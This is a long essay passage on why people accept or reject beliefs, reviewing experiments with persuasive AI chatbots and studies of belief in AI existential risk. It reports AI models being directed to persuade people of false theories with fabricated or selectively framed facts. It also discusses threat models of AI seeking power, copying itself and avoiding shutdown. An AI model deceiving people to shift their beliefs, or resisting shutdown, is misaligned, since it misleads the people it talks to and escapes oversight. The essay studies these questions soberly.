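The averages were similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for their theory. The researchers noticed this only after looking at the results, but the fourth study showed the same pattern. Perhaps some people heard a decisive objection, while supporting arguments were seldom as decisive. The experiment does not test that explanation.

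Accuracy made more difference in the third study. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims, its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but its arguments for them lost most of their effect. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't really do so, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect in the second study.

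Comparing the two studies needs some caution because the researchers recruited their participants separately, and those in the third study were about eleven years younger on average. Within the third study, however, the researchers randomly assigned which side people heard. Even without the conversations in which the AI would not argue for the theory, and matching ones on the other side, arguing for a theory had about 3 points less effect than arguing against it. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

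The likely explanation is that fewer accurate facts support a false theory than count against it. If so, whether the theory is true affects what people believe by limiting what the AI can say to them, even if nobody in the conversation is good at spotting falsehoods. The age of the Mill Bridge affects Ana's belief in much the same way, through a careful reporter.

But accurate claims can also support a false conclusion. In the first two studies, the AI's arguments for a theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. The AI could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless. These conversations resemble Ben's article, which had true premises but a gap in its reasoning. The researchers rated how accurate the claims were, but not how well they supported the conclusion.

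The fourth study tested four newer models with 1,272 people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all moved people strongly in both directions. Claude, for example, raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

Everyone the AI had encouraged to believe a theory then had a second conversation, in which another AI corrected the first one's false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the fourth study, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a second conversation, and the change in their beliefs lasted. This fits the suggestion that the merits of an argument are better at explaining why a belief lasts than why it began. But the second AI had instructions to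 look for false claims, and outside an experiment people may never meet such a critic.

### How many claims, and how many of them true

The largest experiments of this kind concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 issues with 76,977 British adults, then compared their opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Each model followed one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinion less than either strategy.

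Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The strategies differed in other ways too, so this correlation does not show the effect of adding one claim to a conversation and changing nothing else.

The extra claims were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. To test whether the false claims were what persuaded people, the researchers told another model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts, and may have been slightly less so. But the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Many of the opinions were also about what the government should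 do, and it is less clear what would make those true or false than for a claim about who shot Kennedy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that they have since revised. Their four experiments included 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Experienced competitive debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

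The AI wrote far more than the debaters, and far faster. When the researchers made it write messages about as short and as slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who by then had received about eight hours of coaching. This shows that the length and speed of its messages caused much of its advantage. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. That drop is a plausible reason the AI lost its advantage, but shorter messages also leave out other things, and people enjoyed those conversations less.

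We also do not know how a larger number of claims persuades people. The researchers suggest that each claim may add a little weight, or that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. In either case people would be responding to reasons. But they might instead take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. A newspaper reader could take the length of an article about timber piles as the same kind of sign.

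Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well, and listeners whose partners made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partners had lied. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between arguments for and against conspiracy theories, but it supports the same conclusion.

Most of the change did not last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. A historian usually wants to explain beliefs that people held for years, and she may learn little about those from an experiment that measures opinion after 15 minutes.

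### The three readings of symmetry

These results support the verdict rule, which says that a historian must not use her opinion of a belief to decide where to look for its causes. Imagine two people who both rated their belief in a false theory at 50. One rose to 64 because an AI gave him invented evidence, and the other fell to 38 because it gave her real evidence. A historian who looked for vanity or class interest only behind the first belief would miss its cause. The experimenters had to judge whether the theories were false, but they tested whether that made a difference instead of assuming it did.

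The researchers also followed the shared-stock rule, which holds that the same causes are possible for every belief. Because the two groups talked to the same AI and answered the same questions, the researchers could find that only one side suffered much from a ban on inaccurate claims.

These experiments tested only a narrow range of causes, however. They did not vary the participants' upbringing or interests, and Bloor would want to know why these people listened to a chatbot at all. There is some evidence that this matters. When Costello and colleagues combined their four studies, people who said they trusted AI more had moved further in both directions, while people who used it often had moved less. Such trust is a plausible social cause of both true and false beliefs.

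Social causes may also affect what people say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. The AI's arguments against a theory raised the share who would publicly post against it by 22 percentage points. Its arguments for a theory had much less effect on posts, even when they changed private belief by as much. Perhaps people worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputations. If knowledge is what a community endorses, as Bloor holds, true claims might have an advantage in becoming knowledge that they don't have in being believed, although this study only tested posts that nobody would read.

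The same-cause claim is about rational and irrational beliefs, meaning those that meet the believer's own standards and those that break them. The experiments with AI do not separate beliefs in this way. Someone who trusts a fluent but fabricated report may be reasoning as well as anyone could with that evidence. So the similar effects of arguments for and against conspiracy theories are evidence that true and false beliefs can have the same type of cause, but not that rational and irrational beliefs do.

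The Plymouth experiments come closer to testing it, since students who accepted an invalid argument broke a standard that the instructions had just set. Logic and prior belief both seem to have influenced their answers to all four kinds of argument, which gives the claim some support, but validity could increase acceptance only of the valid arguments. In the second experiment, students accepted 62% of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and 13% of the invalid ones. If those who accepted an invalid argument would also have accepted a valid one, about four fifths of the acceptances of the valid arguments depended on validity. For believable conclusions, students accepted 86% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, so the share is less than a quarter. Bloor's reply that everyone used the same capacity for inference would not distinguish those two groups of acceptances.

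None of these experiments included anyone like Cy, who believed because it flattered him that his great-grandfather built the Abbey Bridge. To study his case, an experimenter would have to vary what readers want to be true while keeping the argument the same. The experimenter could give everyone Cy's article and tell a random half of them that one of the three builders was their ancestor.

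## Explaining belief and disbelief in AI risk by the arguments

If Ana doubts what she has read about the Mill Bridge, she can ask a diver to inspect it. Nobody can yet observe whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so people who believe or disbelieve in AI risk must rely more on arguments. Some of these arguments have explicit premises, and researchers have recorded what readers believed before and after reading such arguments.

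### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the most explicit arguments for AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He first released the report in 2021, while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.

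Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. In paraphrase, with 2070 as the deadline, they are:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
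| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not change the structure of the argument.

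Anyone can check the reasoning. The argument is valid, because if all six premises are true, there will be an existential catastrophe by 2070. The arithmetic is also correct, because the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A reader who thinks 40% is absurdly high for premise 5 may have forgotten that the 40% is conditional on AI systems already seeking power and having done enormous damage.

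The premises are much harder to check. Suppose that Dina and Evan both accept Carlsmith's figures for premises 1, 2 and 6. Dina puts premises 3, 4 and 5 at 80%, 90% and 80%, which gives a total of 28%. Evan puts them at 10%, 30% and 5%, which gives 0.07%. Neither has made a mistake in logic or arithmetic, yet Dina's estimate is nearly 400 times Evan's. Reviewers who studied the report closely and supplied their own probabilities have differed at least as much, with totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

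Some evidence bears on the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates them as narrower claims, for example that some capable AI systems with the wrong goals will seek power to achieve them. Researchers can look for signs of this in present systems. But they then have to judge how much they can infer about more capable systems, and Dina and Evan could disagree about that too.

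### A sceptical argument

Sceptics also have explicit arguments. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad considers the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than any human. He argues roughly as follows:

1. The hypothesis predicts that the growth of machine intelligence will accelerate and keep accelerating for some time.
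2. Growth like this is unusual, so we should not expect it without strong evidence.
3. There are reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.
4. The best-known defences of the hypothesis do not supply the evidence it needs.
5. So the hypothesis is improbable.

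One of Thorstad's examples is the computer chip. Engineers have repeatedly doubled the number of transistors on a chip, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

As with Carlsmith's argument, the reasoning is easier to assess than the premises. Someone who accepts premises 2 to 4 should think the hypothesis improbable. But a defender could say that AI systems capable of research would be the extra researchers, and that companies could make millions of copies of them. Whether that would be enough is a matter of judgement, since nobody has tried it on that scale.

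One can accept both arguments, because Carlsmith deliberately puts little weight on self-improvement or on a sudden jump in what AI can do. But Thorstad has also criticised Carlsmith's report directly. Carlsmith supports premise 3 by pointing out that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals. Thorstad replies that this does not show that the systems people build will seek power on a scale that could disempower humanity. Suppose Evan's figures for premises 3 to 5 are so low because he has read this criticism and finds it convincing.

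### Three explanations of what a reader accepts

Why did Carlsmith convince Dina, and Thorstad convince Evan? A reader might accept an argument because it is sound. For an argument made of probabilities, this would mean that the reasoning is correct and the evidence supports the probabilities. A reader might also accept an argument because it supports its conclusion given what they already believed, or because their friends or colleagues treat such arguments as convincing.

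The soundness explanation faces a special difficulty here because the premises are about the future. Even if AI systems disempower humanity in 2060, that event can't have helped cause what Dina believes now. Soundness can influence her only through something in the present, such as experiments that reveal how AI systems pursue goals. The careful reporter similarly connected Ana with the true date of the Mill Bridge, but he could consult the builders' records, and there are no records of future events.

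This explanation also cannot cover both readers, because the same evidence can't support both 28% and 0.07%. It therefore conflicts with the same-cause claim, at least if we explain Evan's belief by something unlike evidence. The historian breaks the verdict rule if she credits Dina with good evidence and Evan with vanity because she is worried about AI herself, but not if she reaches the explanation by testing whether better evidence would change either reader's mind. The shared-stock rule requires her to ask the same questions about both of them.

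Newton-Smith calls an explanation by prior beliefs a minirat account. Dina may already have thought that goals are hard to specify, and Evan that engineers usually fix faults before they become disasters. Given those beliefs, each drew a reasonable conclusion. This explanation satisfies all three readings of symmetry, and a historian can give it without knowing who is right. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, uses a method that suits this kind of explanation, sorting the premises on which people differ into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

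The circle explanation also satisfies all three readings if the historian gives it for both sides. In public arguments, people tend to give it only for their opponents, often along with a claim about their opponents' careers or finances. It may also be compatible with the explanation by prior beliefs, with the circle as the remote cause and the prior beliefs as the near one. For example, Evan may have learned from his colleagues to expect engineers to fix faults.

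We can test these explanations against one another. Suppose we ask Dina for her probability for each premise before she reads the report. If they multiply to 28% and she ends up at about 28%, her prior beliefs explain her response well. If they multiply to 3% and she still ends up at 28%, something else influenced her. We could then give similar readers the same report with different endorsements, to see whether they follow their circle. To test whether the argument's soundness affects belief, we could give some readers a version with an invalid step or with evidence that does not support its premise. Existing studies come close to some of these tests.

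### Readers who stop early

People who believe in AI risk sometimes argue that most of those who have engaged with the arguments accept them, and that sceptics usually have not engaged with them. In a 2019 essay, "But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?", the economist Philip Trammell explains why this may be weak evidence. People who find an argument implausible tend to stop reading it, so those who finish are mostly people who found it plausible from the start. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of how good the argument is.

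The effect can be very large. In the invented example below, 1,000 people start each of two long arguments. Everyone who finds an argument convincing finishes it, but only 1% of those who find it weak do.

| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| Find it convincing, and finish | 600 | 100 |
| Find it weak | 400 | 900 |
| Find it weak, but finish anyway | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement among those who finish | 99% | 92% |
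| Agreement among those who start | 60% | 10% |

Suppose we think an argument is equally likely to be like A or like B, and someone who finished it says she agrees with it. Her agreement is only about 1.08 times as likely with A as with B, so our confidence that the argument is like A should rise from 50% to 52%. If we had instead picked her at random from everyone who started, her agreement would be six times as likely with A, and our confidence should rise to 86%. Knowing how many people finished would also help, but we seldom know this.

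This does not show that the arguments for AI risk are weak. Some of the 891 readers who gave up on argument B may have missed a good final chapter. The same effect makes it hard to judge sceptical arguments, since a worried reader may stop reading Thorstad's paper after two pages.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, who were asked how well they knew certain ideas about AI safety and what they believed about the risk. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The pattern was similar for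 scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be right, but the survey would show the same pattern if disbelief caused unfamiliarity, because researchers who doubted the basic idea never learned the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers surveyed had also taken part in the fellowship during which Field ran the survey, so some of them probably picked up the terms and the worry from the same people.

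### Sceptics who kept reading

One way to avoid Trammell's problem is to give people an incentive to keep going. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and it first published the results in 2023. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament had 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Over four months they exchanged reasons for their forecasts, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasiveness.

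At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong about 2100. In support, they mention that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Since this evidence is about only one side, a historian following the shared-stock rule would look for similar signs among the superforecasters.

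Some commentators thought the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments, so the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which involved 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The table gives their probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

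| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not move in any clear direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

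The participants seem to have understood one another. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group listed much the same ones as the other side had. This is evidence against the idea that people reject the case for AI risk only because they have not followed it, and equally good evidence against the idea that worried people have never met a thoughtful sceptic. However, the sample was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed with one another. People with no settled view might have changed their minds much more.

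Prior beliefs are a better explanation. Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Similarly, Dina and Evan accept the same figure for premise 1 but disagree about premises 3 to 5.

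The groups also differed in beliefs that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Several said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, each perhaps unlikely. One concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive" too, meaning that survival would require many things to go right. If five independent safeguards each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five would hold would be only about 59%. Logic does not determine whether to count the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, and which of these people start with can greatly affect the probability they reach.

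A defender of the strong programme would ask where these habits of thought came from, and the study gives some support to the circle explanation. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The superforecasters had earned their reputation by predicting events a year or two ahead, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. When the researchers asked participants which future events would change their minds, one of the most informative for both groups was whether their peers had changed theirs.

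Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared than simply conform. In that case, a person's circle gives her reasons. To distinguish this from conformity, a researcher could tell Dina that five colleagues had lowered their estimates after reading a paper she had already read. If she lowered hers too, conformity would be a more likely explanation, though she might also have concluded that she had underrated the paper.

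### Shorter encounters with the arguments

Few people will ever spend 80 hours on this subject. The research group AI Impacts tried something closer to ordinary reading. Its members wrote the list published as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. The results appear in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*

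The median answer was 11% and the mean 24%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer, for an average increase of about 1.3 points. In a group of 500, about 100 people would move up and 75 would move down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly one time in fifteen. The arguments may have had a small effect on average, but the poll is weak evidence of it.

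AI Impacts included a control, presented as another argument that AI might threaten humanity, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it did third worst at raising their estimates. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. If so, asking people how compelling they find an argument is a poor way to learn whether it will change their beliefs about its supposed conclusion.

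The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate of the risk, around 5%, which was lower than most readers' own estimates, so a reader who trusted experts had reason to become less worried. Counterarguments may also have lowered estimates. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose on average. The researchers did not assign counterarguments at random within one poll, so other differences between the polls could be responsible. Still, these results suggest that readers respond to an argument's content and how it bears on what they already think, even when the average estimate hardly changes.

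In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine-learning researchers introductions to AI safety. The participants preferred technical pieces written by and for machine-learning researchers to more philosophical ones. Carlsmith's report was among the less popular readings. The participants may prefer technical writing because it fits better with what they know, or simply because their colleagues respect it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same text and varying only whether it is attributed to an engineer or a philosopher.

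Field's survey tested whether reading changes specialists' beliefs. Each respondent got one of four readings at random: a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, a warning about new technologies in general, a vivid account of rapid progress in the near future, or, for comparison, a news story that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

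A more recent study found larger changes. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 50% to 57%. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

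| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern makes sense if newcomers heard reasons that were new to them. But newcomers might also defer more readily to a confident speaker, or to the mood of a room full of worried people. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk about something else, and one of the two researchers was the speaker.

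People who had already heard a lot about the arguments began the evening with estimates similar to those of newcomers. If hearing the arguments raised belief lastingly, we would expect the first group to start higher. The effect may fade, as most of the effect of political persuasion did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Or perhaps few newcomers would attend a talk with that title unless they were already worried. This would be another selection effect like Trammell's, but on who starts listening rather than who finishes.

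For the same reason, the audience is a poor guide to opinion in general. The closest comparison is a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. People disagree less about taking precautions. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 96% of the audience did after the event in 2026. In Field's sample, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. So many specialists seem to think the risks are exaggerated but still worth worrying about. Several of the sceptical forecasters took the same view,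 and one said that even 1% would be a high risk.

### Watching AI systems improve

Events, as well as arguments, could have changed people's minds in these years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, became publicly alarmed in 2023 after seeing how fast AI systems were improving. The persuasion tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the smaller project began just after the release of GPT-4. With no comparison group that followed the news but did not discuss the arguments, we can't tell how much of the small change in participants' views was due to the news and how much to the arguments.

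The sceptics said that demonstrations would influence them more than theory. Participants thought one of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if testers found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if they did not. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

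Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that he will put it above 1% by 2030, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Carlsmith's 2023 essay "Predictable Updating about AI Risk" discusses the reverse mistake. If someone says the risk is 1% but thinks there is an even chance that she will say 10% once she has seen more powerful systems, her estimate should already be at least 5%, which is half of 10%. People who wait for a demonstration they fully expect to see are leaving that expectation out of their present estimate.

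Progress in AI has surprised both groups. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But short-term accuracy overall gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

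This is less puzzling because the progress bears on some premises more than others. A medal in mathematics is evidence that highly capable systems are coming, which is Carlsmith's premise 1, and the sceptics in the smaller project already accepted something similar. The medal is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would seek power or whether anyone could stop them, which is where the sceptics disagreed with the others. An experiment in which an AI system tried to avoid being shut down would bear on those questions more directly.

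To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the systems, a researcher could vary both. Imagine 400 people who all put the risk at 10%, divided at random into four equal groups. One group reads Carlsmith's argument, one watches a recording of an AI system resisting shutdown in a test, one does both and one does neither. Suppose the average stays at 10% with neither, rises to 12% with either one alone, and reaches 20% with both. The separate effects add up to only 4 points, and the other 6 come from the combination. That could happen because someone who has read the argument sees the test as a small case of premise 4, while someone who hasn't may see only a faulty program. Barnes and Bloor said that one thing is evidence for another only against a background of assumptions. Here the argument would supply some of those assumptions, so a researcher couldn't credit all 10 points to either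 the argument or the recording.
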